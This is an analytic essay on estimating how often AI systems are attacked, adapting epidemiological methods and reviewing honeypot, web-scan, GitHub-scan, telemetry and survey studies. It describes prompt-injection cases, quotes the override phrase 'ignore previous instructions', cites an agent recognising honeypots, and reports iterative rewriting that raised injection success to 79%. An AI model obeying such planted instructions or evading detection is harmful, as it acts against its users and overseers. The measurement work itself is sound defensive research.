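Rankings of products by vulnerability count are weaker still. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, an opinion piece in a computing journal, imagines a passenger choosing between two aeroplanes. One plane's mechanic has found no problems, while the other's has a long record of everything she has repaired in ten years. Similarly, a product may have many records because its maker looks for flaws and fixes them. OpenClaw's 200 records in one quarter are a reason to update it promptly, but they do not show that it is less secure than a rival that nobody has examined.

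CVE records are reliable for narrower purposes. A company can look up whether its version of Langflow has a known flaw. A researcher can show that a type of flaw exists in AI agents, and can use the number of distinct, verified records as a minimum count of such flaws. Patterns within one product can also be informative. The same opinion piece proposes measuring how many of a project's reported flaws are of a type the project has had before. If 150 of OpenClaw's next 200 records repeated its earlier access-control mistakes, that would suggest, regardless of how hard researchers had looked, that its developers were patching holes one at a time without fixing the design.

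## Disease surveillance methods for incomplete reports

Neither the CVE catalogue nor the incident databases can show how many attacks they missed. Epidemiologists have worked on the same problem for decades, because most sick people never appear in a health department's figures. They picture the cases of a disease as a pyramid, with everyone who falls ill at the base. Some of these people see a doctor, and some of those give a sample. The health department hears only of the few at the top whose laboratory tested for the right germ and found it. American laboratories confirm about 56,000 *Salmonella* infections a year, while an estimated 2.2 million people fall ill.

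The pyramid closely resembles the six filters between an attack and a published count, so some of the methods that epidemiologists built for it carry over to attacks on AI systems, at least in theory.

### Multiplying up from reported cases

The simplest method corrects for missed cases by multiplying the number of reported cases by one divided by the inclusion probability, which is the chance that a case is counted. If one sick person in six sees a doctor, one in five of those patients gives a sample, and the laboratory finds the germ in 80% of the samples that contain it, the inclusion probability is 1/6 × 1/5 × 0.8, or one in 37.5, and the multiplier is 37.5.

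Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, used multipliers to estimate that 31 pathogens cause 9.4 million foodborne illnesses a year, with 55,961 hospital stays and 1,351 deaths. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) updated the work under the same title for the leading pathogens, and put the toll in 2019 at 9.9 million illnesses, 53,300 hospital stays and 931 deaths. Their estimate for *Campylobacter*, a bacterium common in raw chicken, goes like this:

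| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| Infections that laboratories confirm in a year | 72,218 |
| Multiply by 52.8 for illnesses that nobody diagnosed | 3.81 million |
| Remove the 19% that people caught abroad | 3.09 million |
| Keep the 57% that came from food | 1.76 million |

The published figure of 1.87 million is the average of 10,000 runs of the calculation, each with slightly different inputs. The 90% interval is wide, from about 0.7 to 3.8 million.

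The confirmed infections come from FoodNet, a network of ten sites covering about 15% of the population, whose staff collect results from laboratories instead of waiting for reports. Sensors for attacks could follow the same model. Most of the 52.8 comes from a survey that asked people whether they had recently had diarrhoea, seen a doctor and given a sample.

Each multiplier is specific to a disease. For invasive *Listeria* infections it is only 1.7, because nearly everyone that ill receives medical care. For *Clostridium perfringens*, a common cause of food poisoning at large meals, the researchers had no survey data on diagnosis, so they used the *Salmonella* multiplier. They estimated 889,000 illnesses a year from 811 confirmed ones, with an interval from 19,300 to 3.09 million. *Food-related illness and death in the United States*, a 1999 predecessor of these estimates, had already applied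 a *Salmonella* multiplier of 38 to other diseases, while noting that investigators abroad had found multipliers five to ten times lower. Using a single multiplier for all attacks on AI systems would be even worse than borrowing one between diseases, since the theft of a model's weights and a failed jailbreak have very different chances of becoming known.

The survey can also introduce errors. Hedberg, Johnson and colleagues (2011) argued in a letter that the 2011 estimate of illnesses with no identified cause was probably too high, because results from the survey behind it seemed to vary with how much norovirus was going around.

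Changes of method are the main danger when inferring trends. The *Campylobacter* estimate more than doubled between the two American editions, from 845,000 to 1.87 million. But the multiplier rose from 30.3 to 52.8, mainly because the researchers calculated it differently, and the increase in the multiplier alone would raise the estimate 1.7-fold. Laboratories had also switched to faster tests that find infections the old cultures missed. Scallan Walter and colleagues say that both changes may have contributed to the increase, so the estimates don't show that *Campylobacter* infections doubled. It is better to recalculate the old year by the new method. *Foodborne Illness, Australia, Circa 2000 and Circa 2010* did this, and its estimate for 2000 was lower than the one published earlier.

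Mengesha and colleagues tried using a multiplier to estimate the number of victims of investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Multiplying by about 20 gives roughly 850,000 and 1.24 million victims. The complaint rate is old and covers mass-market fraud of every kind, and nobody knows how many of the complaints involved a deepfake. The calculation also uses the same multiplier for both years, so the estimated number of victims grew 1.5-fold only because complaints did. Correcting the trend would require measuring the complaint rate again for each year. Mengesha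 and colleagues classified the question as unanswerable on current data.

A multiplier for attacks on AI systems would require the probability that an operator notices an attack, recognises it and reports it. A survey could estimate the reporting step by asking a random sample of firms that run AI agents how many attacks they found last year and how many they reported. HackerOne's survey of 111 security leaders is too small and self-selected for this. No survey can estimate how often operators notice attacks, because, unlike a person with diarrhoea, who knows they are ill, a firm may not know that its assistant followed a planted instruction.

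### Cases not yet reported

Some attacks are missing from a count only because they have not been reported yet. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) studied 859 data breaches from 2018 to 2023. IBNR is an insurance term for "incurred but not reported". Of the breaches that happened in January 2022, 5 became public that month and 18 more in February. By the end of December, the total was 91. A chart of breaches by the month they happened, drawn at the end of January, would have appeared to show a sharp drop.

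To correct for this, an analyst makes a table with a row for each month in which incidents happened and a column for each month of delay before they became public. The old rows are complete, while the recent ones still have empty cells. From the old rows the analyst learns what share of incidents is normally public after one month, two months and so on, and then applies it to the recent ones:

estimated total = incidents known so far ÷ share normally known by this point

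If a quarter of attacks normally become public within two months, and 30 attacks from a given month are public two months later, the estimated total for that month is 120.

Scaling up very early counts this way is unreliable. For January 2022, the first month brought in 5 of the eventual 91 reports, so each early report stood for about 18 breaches. February had 10 early reports, which by January's ratio would mean 182 breaches, but only 75 were known by the end of December. Xu and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to 60 months at once. It lets both the number of breaches and the pattern of delays change gradually, and it gives a range. On simulated data, its estimates had a correlation of 0.55 with the true counts, and some were too low. Xu and colleagues consider this good performance. The model is better than reading the raw chart, but I would not announce a turning point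 based on it.

The correction assumes that incidents become public about as fast as they used to. If a new law raises the share of incidents known after two months from 25% to 50%, and the analyst still divides by 25%, the estimate doubles even if the number of attacks hasn't changed. The method also can't recover incidents that never become public, or that take longer to do so than the longest delay in the table. Xu and colleagues left out breaches with a delay of more than a year.

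That limit would be serious for AI incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, where both dates were known, the date in the database trailed the start of the harm by a median of 117 days, and by more than 485 days for a quarter of those incidents. Only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents had a known start date. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found an average delay of 170 days for 75 incidents with driverless cars, but a median of one day for deepfakes, and 97.7% of those were recorded within four months. A single correction for the whole database would therefore overestimate recent deepfake incidents and underestimate recent driverless car incidents.

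The same paper also adjusts for exposure and media attention. For driverless cars, it uses the miles that companies report to California. For deepfakes, it uses the number of "stars" that users gave eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, halving each star's weight every 24 months. California also requires companies to report collisions, so the researchers could compare their press-based series with a nearly complete one. They concluded that the models were not adequate by themselves, and proposed that panels of experts use them to judge which phase a type of incident has reached, such as rare, expanding or endemic.

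Insurers have an interest in this correction because they must set money aside for claims they have not yet received. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) applied it to data from AIR Worldwide, which models catastrophes for insurers. The data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the work.

Applying the correction to attacks on AI systems requires the attack and publication dates of perhaps a few hundred cases. Both dates are available for some, such as the Cline attack. An analyst could also pick out the attacks among the 4,276 dated incidents, but there are probably too few to show whether delays are getting shorter.

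### Test positivity

Cases can rise because the infection is spreading or because clinics are testing more people. Test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, helps distinguish the two. Suppose a city runs 1,000 tests one week and finds 100 infections, a positivity of 10%, then finds 200 the next week. If it ran 1,000 tests in the second week, positivity has doubled to 20% and the infection is probably spreading. If it ran 3,000, positivity has fallen to 6.7%, and much or all of the increase probably comes from the extra testing. In May 2020 the World Health Organization advised governments to wait until positivity had stayed at 5% or lower for two weeks before lifting Covid restrictions. A high figure suggests that a country is testing mainly the very ill and missing most other infections.

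Positivity is useful as a check on the count, but it is a poor measure of how many people are infected because it depends on who gets tested. Clinics test the sickest people first, so positivity tends to fall as testing widens, even if infections are rising slowly. A shortage of tests tends to raise positivity.

For attacks on AI systems, the equivalent of a disease test is an inspection, such as a filter scanning a prompt or an investigator examining an account. Check Point's monthly detection rate is a positivity rate for scanned prompts, and an update to the filter can change it. A positivity rate for investigated accounts would be more informative about detection effort. If a company opens three times as many investigations and bans twice as many attackers, the number of bans per investigation has fallen by a third, and the rise in bans is weak evidence of a rise in attacks.

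Analysts have to calculate the yield separately for each reason for inspection. Amazon's staff confirmed 0.4% of the items that its training-data scan flagged and 88% of the hotline tips, so a change in the mix of scan flags and tips would greatly change the overall yield even if the material stayed the same. AI companies must already know how many accounts their investigators open and why. They don't routinely publish these figures, and this would be one of the easier gaps to fill, since the figures reveal little that an attacker could use.

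### More diagnoses without more deaths

South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound as an inexpensive extra. Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Gilbert Welch reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2014 that by 2011 doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate. It had become the country's most common cancer, with more than 40,000 people diagnosed a year. Deaths from it had stayed between 300 and 400 a year for a decade.

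If the disease itself had become 15 times as common, deaths from it should have risen sharply too. The better explanation is that many healthy adults have tiny thyroid tumours that never cause trouble, and the scans found them. Most of the patients had surgery anyway. After doctors publicised the problem in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year.

The lesson is to compare a count with an outcome that comes to light whether or not anybody is looking for it. Software flaws in 2026 followed a milder version of the Korean pattern. In VulnCheck's figures, published flaws rose 45% and exploited ones rose 10%, although someone also has to notice that a flaw is being exploited. For attacks on AI systems, the best equivalent of deaths may be financial loss. When thieves use a customer's stolen access key, the customer gets a bill for computing they did not use, however poor their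 monitoring is. Cloud and AI companies know how often they refund such bills. The yearly total of refunds, divided by the number of paying customers, would be a useful check on reports of "LLMjacking", though a change in refund policy would make the years before and after it hard to compare.

The Korean argument is weaker when applied to attacks. Few people believe that thyroid cancer really spread and that early treatment saved all the extra patients, because the two effects would have had to cancel out almost exactly, year after year. With attacks, such cancelling is quite likely, because a filter that detects a planted instruction usually blocks it too. Attempts could therefore triple while losses stay flat, in which case the flat losses would reflect good defence and be almost useless for estimating how often attackers try.

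### Reports that follow publicity

Drug regulators rely heavily on voluntary reports of side effects, and publicity can greatly increase their number. Most New Zealand patients with an underactive thyroid took a thyroid hormone tablet called Eltroxin. In 2007 its maker changed the tablet's inactive ingredients and appearance. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years. It received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, as the tablets became a national news story. The active ingredient was the same, and tests found that the new tablets delivered it equally well. Kate Faasse and colleagues later compared reports from before and after television items about the tablets, and found that reports of the symptoms mentioned on television increased more than reports of other symptoms.

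Many of these patients did feel ill, and some may have reacted to the switch. But the number of reports mostly reflected how many people had heard that the tablets might be the cause. Voluntary reporting systems in other fields carry warnings about this problem. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA tells users of its voluntary aviation reporting system that the reports cannot show the total frequency of events or a stable trend.

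The Guardian's article on industrial-scale deepfake fraud, which drew on the AI Incident Database, could have prompted reports in the same way. A reader who had lost money to a strange video call the previous year could now recognize it as a possible deepfake and had a reason to report it.

Analysts can repeat Faasse's comparison for attacks. If a news story describes instructions hidden in calendar invitations, and reports of that attack rise the next month while reports of other routes stay level, publicity is a likely cause, though attackers may also have copied the method from the story. Dates offer a second check. Publicity prompts people to report old events, so if half the events in a surge happened before the story came out, the surge is partly due to increased reporting. Both checks need the text of each report, the date of the event and the date of submission. The AI Incident Database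 has all three for many entries, but it adds so few attacks on AI systems that a publicity effect would be hard to see. HackerOne and the AI companies' own abuse desks receive far more reports but keep them private.

### Estimating the total from two lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, tag and release them, and later catch more. If 40% of the second catch have tags, the first catch probably included about 40% of all the fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the reasoning behind this method, called capture-recapture, and notes that people have used it to estimate the number of faults in a large program. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many patients a disease registry has missed. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites several such studies, including one of tuberculosis in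 Portugal and one that checked a cancer registry against insurance records.

With two lists of incidents, the formula is:

estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) ÷ incidents on both lists

Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 60 appear on both. The estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500. The lists together contain 290 different incidents, so about 210 are missing from both. A common adjustment for small numbers gives 497, with a range of roughly 420 to 580 from chance alone.

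If the lists share 90 incidents instead of 60, the estimate falls to 200 × 150 ÷ 90 = 333, because a bigger overlap makes the lists look more complete. This inference is valid if each list found its incidents independently, but not if they share a source. Suppose 500 attacks occurred, 333 of them reached the news, and two databases collected 200 and 150 entries from the news. Even if the databases chose articles without regard to each other, they would share about 90 entries, because both drew from the same 333 attacks. The formula would then return 333, the number of attacks that reached the news. The estimate would miss the other 167 because they could not appear on either list.

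*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes the three large public AI incident databases (AIID, AIM and the AIAAIC Repository) as collections of incidents reported in the news media. This shared source increases the overlap between the databases, as does the greater likelihood that dramatic incidents reach all of them, and both effects lower the estimate of total incidents.

Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If an analyst fails to recognise 15 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because the titles differ, the estimate rises from 500 to 667. *Whose Risks Count?* merged records from all three databases and told its language models to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. This rule suits a catalogue but would inflate a capture-recapture estimate. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* pooled 9,705 records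 without removing duplicates between the databases, so its total can't be used for capture-recapture. An analyst who used the news databases would have errors in both directions and no way to know which was larger.

#### A test with AI agents

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested how well the method estimates the number of AI agent actions missing from every log, using sessions where the true number was known. This number matters when investigating an attack. In each run, software replayed recorded agent sessions with 316 to 353 actions. Two logs recorded the actions as they happened, and a third source showed what had changed by the end, such as an edited customer record. Theodoro then simultaneously shut down the programs that carried the two logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8% of the actions appeared in none of the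 three sources.

With all three sources, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly because a laptop went to sleep or ran low on battery. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. The two logs had failed together, so each looked complete when checked against the other. Two databases that depend on the same newspapers would also tend to miss the same incidents, which would make the estimate too low.

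Other tests by Theodoro are just as relevant to attackers who hide. When the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the kinds of action that the third source couldn't detect, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so an analyst would have had no warning.

For attacks on AI systems, the method needs at least two lists that find attacks in different ways, with enough detail to match entries. The public lists do not meet the first condition. A single company could do better with its private data, using the accounts that its classifiers flagged and staff confirmed as one list and the accounts named in outside tips as the other. These lists would not be fully independent, since a careless attacker is easier for everyone to find, so the estimate would probably be too low. It would still give the company a likely minimum for the number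 of attackers it missed. None of the AI company threat reports described earlier includes such an estimate.

### Why attackers are harder to count than germs

All these methods assume that the chance of detecting a case stays stable long enough to be measured. Unlike a bacterium, an attacker can probe a filter, see what gets blocked, and change the wording that afternoon. Suppose a company finds that it catches one attack in ten and multiplies its counts by ten from then on. If attackers learn to avoid half the detections, the company will record half as many attacks and report a false 50% fall, which will look more scientific because the counts were adjusted.

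Germs sometimes escape a test. In 2006 doctors in the Swedish county of Halland noticed that reported chlamydia infections had dropped by about a quarter. The drop came from missed cases rather than fewer infections, because a variant had spread that lacked the piece of DNA the county's test looked for. Once laboratories knew, they switched to tests that looked for a different piece. The variant could not respond to the switch, whereas a person trying to avoid detection could have looked for a way around the new test too.

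Attackers also choose their targets. A survey of one American in a thousand can help estimate norovirus rates in the rest, because the virus infects people largely regardless of income. An attacker who wants credentials will target coding agents at software companies, and may move to hospitals next month if a new tool makes them easier to attack. A correction measured at software companies will not fit hospitals. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their framework, which borrows from epidemiology, assumes that risk builds up passively as people use a system.

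The last difference, the lack of a shared case definition, is the easiest to fix. FoodNet's survey counts an acute diarrhoeal illness as three or more loose stools in 24 hours, lasting more than a day or bad enough to interfere with daily activities, in someone without a chronic condition that explains it. The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, but they are the same across sites such as Georgia and Oregon. People who count attacks on AI systems use units that range from single prompts to whole campaigns, so a multiplier or delay measured for one count can't be applied to the others. A narrow definition would be enough to start with, for example "an AI agent carried out an action because of instructions that an outsider had planted in material it read". It would leave out most jailbreaks and every blocked attempt, but two companies could apply it and get numbers that a third party could compare.

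## Measurements that do not depend on voluntary reports

The corrections epidemiologists use start from reported cases, and they go wrong when people change how they report. Another approach is to decide in advance where to look and what to count, then look the same way every year.

Suppose 20,000 companies run AI agents, and inspectors pick 1,000 of them at random each year. If the inspectors find 30 companies with a hijacked agent in the first year and 60 in the second, hijackings have roughly doubled, regardless of how journalists, lawyers and security vendors influenced voluntary reporting in between. The inspectors know that each company had a one-in-20 chance of being inspected because they set that chance themselves. Nobody knows the chance that a hijacking ends up in a database of volunteered cases, and collecting more such cases wouldn't reveal it. The inspectors may overlook some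 hijackings, but if they use the same checks in both years and attackers don't get better at hiding, they will overlook about the same share each time.

### The precedent in crime statistics

Police records include the crimes that victims report and officers write down. Since 1982, interviewers for the survey now called the Crime Survey for England and Wales have asked a random sample of residents about crimes they experienced in the past twelve months, whether or not they told the police.

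In 2014 inspectors found that the police were failing to record about one in five crimes reported to them, and one in three violent crimes. Forces then tightened their procedures. In the year to March 2015, recorded violence against the person rose by 23%, while the survey found no significant change in violence. Official statisticians attributed much of the rise to better recording.

Police figures and surveys can move in opposite directions. The FBI's first figures for 2022, compiled from police department data, showed violent crime in the United States falling by about 2%. The government's victim survey found that the rate of violent victimisation had risen from 16.5 to 23.5 per 1,000 people aged 12 and over. The FBI later revised its figures to show a rise. The survey has gaps too, since it can't interview murder victims. It also includes many minor assaults that the police never hear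 about.

Attacks on AI systems have no equivalent with forty years of history, but researchers have begun to count some of them by fixed methods.

### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy with no real users, so anyone who connects to it is attacking, scanning or there by mistake. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a honeypot that imitates Ollama, a program for running AI models. It has no model behind it, but it answers in Ollama's format with realistic delays and replies to common test prompts. Four copies ran from 29 June to 20 September 2026, with a basic and a more responsive version in a commercial data centre and the same pair on a university network. They logged 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

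About 79% of the requests were only checks of what the server was running, and many of the rest were trivial prompts, such as simple sums, probably sent to test whether a model would answer. Some visitors tried to read files of passwords and cloud credentials, install software that mines cryptocurrency, and create models whose built-in instructions included a demand for a Bitcoin donation.

The trend from such a decoy depends heavily on whether one counts requests or distinct addresses. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, 22% of all requests the four decoys recorded. The busiest decoy logged almost eight times as many requests as the quietest, but the number of distinct addresses per decoy ranged only from 717 to 1,423. Counts of distinct addresses are therefore steadier, although one attacker can rent many addresses.

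SOCRadar's *Enumeration Campaign* dates the surge that dominates GreyNoise's decoy figures to between 28 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. All the other weeks in those figures together produced about 10,900 sessions. A monthly chart would show a spike around New Year, and a comparison of 2025 with 2026 would depend on how the surge's sessions were split between the two years.

Adding decoys also raises the total number of requests. HIVE-AI, another decoy project that Elzer and colleagues describe, received 16,682 requests at one site in 20 days, or 834 a day. The four Ollama decoys together received about 3,460 a day, or 866 each, almost the same as HIVE-AI. The two results are not strictly comparable, because HIVE-AI imitated five different services.

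Even a perfectly stable decoy measures only the attack rate per server. To estimate the total number of attacks, an analyst also needs the number of real servers that attackers can reach. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted open Ollama servers by scanning the entire IPv4 address range every day from February 2025 to February 2026. The count rose 53%, from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last. If the attack rate per server had stayed constant, decoy logs would have stayed flat while attacks on real servers grew by about half.

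Server counts also depend on the length of the period they cover. Over the year, Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 different addresses, more than nine times the number open on a typical day late in that period, because a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. Anyone who compared a yearly total with an earlier daily count would wrongly report a tenfold increase.

Decoys mostly attract programs that try every address on the internet. An attacker targeting a particular bank's assistant has no reason to visit them. Elzer and colleagues recorded no indirect prompt injection, but their decoys didn't read web pages or email, so this is not evidence that it is rare. Capable attackers may also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI hacking agent that correctly recognised open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the telltale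 signs, and in 19% without the list. If more attackers adopt such a list, decoys will log fewer attacks even if the true number has not fallen.

### Scans for planted instructions

Researchers can also search public text for instructions planted for AI systems to read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) describes the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that Check Point cited. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as real instructions to AI systems.

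The better-known total of about 15,300 also includes cases found through two search engines for internet-connected machines. Those cases did not come from the 1.2 billion addresses, so the correct rate is about 10 per million addresses, not the 13 per million obtained by dividing 15,300 by 1.2 billion.

The 12,075 instructions were on only 285 websites, so one site owner can change the total by hundreds by editing a page template. Many were also not attacks in the ordinary sense. Of the full 15,300, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to detect bots, while about 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation.

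Khodayari and colleagues then checked archived copies of the same pages to see how long the instructions last. Among pages with an archived copy, 66% contained an instruction a year earlier, 77% six months earlier and 93% three months earlier. Many instructions therefore persist, but the rising percentages can't show that the number of instructions grew, because the researchers started from pages that had one in October 2025 and so missed every page whose owner had removed one before then. The percentages would still rise if site owners had removed 10,000 instructions that year and planted only 3,000.

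#### Repeating the scan

Measuring a trend requires running the same search on several editions. Google did this and announced in April 2026 that instructions it classed as malicious had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, and the rise would clearly exceed chance only if the first scan had found at least about 90 independent cases. Google described just "a small number" of attempts at data theft and some attempts to delete a user's files.

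Google also gave no sign of having adjusted for the size of the archive, which varies between 2 and 3 billion pages an edition. If the rate of planted instructions per page stayed constant, the largest editions would contain 50% more of them than the smallest. Dividing by the number of pages corrects for this, but not for changes in the mix of sites the crawler visits. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) notes that Common Crawl's published statistics describe each edition without modelling what it samples, and that any study of change over time has to deal with this.

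For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026), of the security company Radware, collected all 95 million public issues (bug reports or requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes) that people created on GitHub from June to September 2026. They searched these for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an AI agent receives in full. Language models picked out the text addressed to AI, and the researchers reviewed every remaining candidate by hand.

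| 2026 | New items | Hidden text addressed to AI | Per million items | Attacks | Attacks without one prolific account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 million | 133 | 7.0 | 15 | 4 |
| July | 22.0 million | 202 | 9.2 | 5 | 5 |
| August | 24.8 million | 364 | 14.7 | 8 | 8 |
| September | 29.4 million | 452 | 15.4 | 4 | 4 |

The number of hidden instructions to AI on GitHub doubled in four months, but most of the growth came from projects that leave hidden notes for their own agents, for example to stop two agents from working on the same bug. Attacks, which Nakibly and Babo define as attempts to make somebody else's agent act against that person's interests, did not grow.

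Whether the attack rate fell depends on whether one account's attacks are counted. In June, that account posted the same bait in eleven of its own projects, telling any agent that worked on them to endorse the account's other projects first. The rate dropped by more than half between the first two months and the last two if those eleven attacks are included, but was 0.22 per million items in both periods if they are not. Only 21 attacks remain without them, so chance could be hiding a doubling or a halving of the true rate.

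Two of the study's side results show why easier methods would have produced a worse trend. When Nakibly and Babo ran a phrase search on a month of GitHub posts, only 7 of the 123 candidates were real attacks. Many of the others were security discussions that quoted attacks, so an unchecked phrase count would rise whenever people talked more about prompt injection. The researchers also found that by August 2026, GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, held only about 2% of the issues they had collected, so a chart of its raw counts could show attacks almost disappearing.

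The scan covers only hidden text, so its rules would have excluded the Cline case, in which the attacker put the instructions in the visible title of a bug report.

#### Bait and success

A planted instruction has no effect unless an AI system reads and follows it, and scans can't observe that. Both teams therefore tested the instructions they had found. Nakibly and Babo gave 43 attacks, including some from before June, to five current models acting as the targeted agents with simulated tools. Four models followed none of the attacks, and the smallest and fastest model followed 8. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages with planted instructions, and the models followed them in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The rate reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text.

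These tests use fixed wording, but a determined attacker would keep rewriting. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let software revise each failed instruction based on the agent's response. Instructions that worked on a few percent of tasks as originally found succeeded 79% of the time on average after revision. A scan could therefore show a constant amount of bait while successful attacks rose because attackers had learned to write better bait.

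### Provider telemetry with a denominator

A company that runs an AI product knows how many items the product processed, an exposure figure that outsiders lack. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 196,682 résumés from the recruitment-software company hireEZ. Some applicants hide text in white or tiny type so that screening software reads it but the recruiter doesn't. The researchers ran the same detector on all the résumés, old and new, so an update to the detector could not create a jump partway through the data.

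The longer of the two series covers July 2019 to December 2025. The share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the shorter series, which covers about 5,000 résumés a month from another hireEZ product, the share fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

Over the same months, the estimated number of manipulated résumés in that second product rose because far more people were applying, even though the share of résumés that were manipulated fell.

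Incident reports for 2025 gave a very different impression. HackerOne reported a 540% rise in prompt-injection flaws that year. Both figures can be right, because HackerOne counted reported flaws and hireEZ counted doctored résumés. But only hireEZ's figures measure attempts as a share of opportunities, and that share was falling.

The decline is weak evidence that prompt injection in general is becoming less common, because more than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden keywords or invented experience but no instructions. Applicants were already using this tactic against older screening software in 2019. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have become more cautious, but the data would look the same if applicants had found better ways to hide the text.

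The level of hidden text is less certain than its trend. As a validation check, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had passed as clean, and found no hidden text. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, the detectors would have missed more than 1,800 résumés, about twice the 878 that at least one of them flagged.

Perplexity's figures on injections lack the denominator needed to calculate an attack rate. The company's AI browser reads web pages for its users, and between September 2025 and September 2026 its classifier flagged about 603,000 pages as possible injections. Chen, Zhang and colleagues added a sample of other pages with suspicious phrases, then had three models vote twice on each page. The models confirmed only 58,036 pages, so they confirmed at most about one in ten of the classifier's flags. The researchers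 were building a test set for detectors and began with the suspicious pages. With the number of pages the browser read each month, Perplexity could calculate an attack rate from the confirmed cases, which are dated.

### Asking organisations

Decoys, scans and telemetry each cover one kind of system, but a survey with properly chosen respondents can represent every organisation in a country.

Commercial polls about attacks on AI systems give widely different results. In 2025 HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, reported that 74% of the 250 IT leaders it surveyed definitely knew of an AI breach at their organisation in the previous year. The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders that spring, and 32% said their AI applications had been attacked through the prompt in the past twelve months. IBM's yearly study of data breaches found that 13% of organisations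 had a breach of an AI model or application, even though all 600 in the study had suffered a data breach of some kind. The three surveys asked different questions of different people. If they had appeared in successive years in that order, the differences between their results could have been mistaken for a decline.

People who agree to answer a security vendor's poll may be more worried about security than most, or more likely to have had an incident. Weighting the answers can correct for company size or industry, but not for people's reasons for taking part.

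The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey draws its businesses at random from an official register, so even small firms with no interest in security have a known chance of selection. Some businesses refuse to take part, which reintroduces a little selection bias. For the 2025 edition, interviewers spoke to 2,180 businesses between August and December 2024, and 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. This was down from 50% a year earlier, mainly because fewer very small and small firms noticed phishing.

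Incident reports rose over much the same period. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's response team, helped with 430 incidents in the year to August 2024, up from 371. Both trends may be real, because the survey mostly counts everyday phishing while the response team deals with serious intrusions. But someone with only the response team's figures would think the typical British firm was facing more attacks, and the survey suggests the opposite.

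#### What respondents get wrong

The survey counts only the breaches and attacks that businesses noticed. About three-quarters of large businesses in the 2025 edition reported one, compared with 43% of businesses overall. Attackers prefer large firms, but large firms also have staff and software to spot attacks. Attacks on AI systems are even harder to notice, and in IBM's study a further 8% of organisations did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI.

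Respondents also forget minor events and sometimes place a memorable event from fourteen months ago in the past year. The American crime survey returns to the same households every six months, so interviewers can check whether a respondent is describing something they have already reported. If such mistakes are equally common every year, they don't distort the trend, but a widely reported attack could change how common they are by reminding respondents of old incidents.

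A few extreme answers can ruin the estimate from any survey question that asks for a number. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research examined this problem in surveys of cybercrime losses in 2011. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Counts of prompt injections have the same problem. Suppose 499 firms each blocked ten last year, and one firm with a very sensitive filter logged two million. The average is about 4,000 per firm, but it falls to ten if that one firm drops out the next year. The share of firms with at least one attack barely changes, so it is the better figure to track.

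A general survey can give only a rough estimate of the share of firms that noticed an attack, because few firms will have anything to report. If 400 of 2,000 businesses use AI agents and 2% of those noticed an attack, the estimate rests on eight firms. A doubling to sixteen the next year could still be chance. A survey meant to track attacks on AI agents would have to interview several thousand firms that use them.

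Interviewing more firms would not reveal attacks that nobody noticed. The survey's organisers could estimate the share of attacks that go unnoticed by getting some respondents' permission to send their AI agents a harmless planted instruction, then asking months later whether anyone had spotted it. If one firm in five had, the reported number of attacked firms would need multiplying by about five, at least for attacks of that type. Repeating the test each year would show whether firms had become better at noticing.

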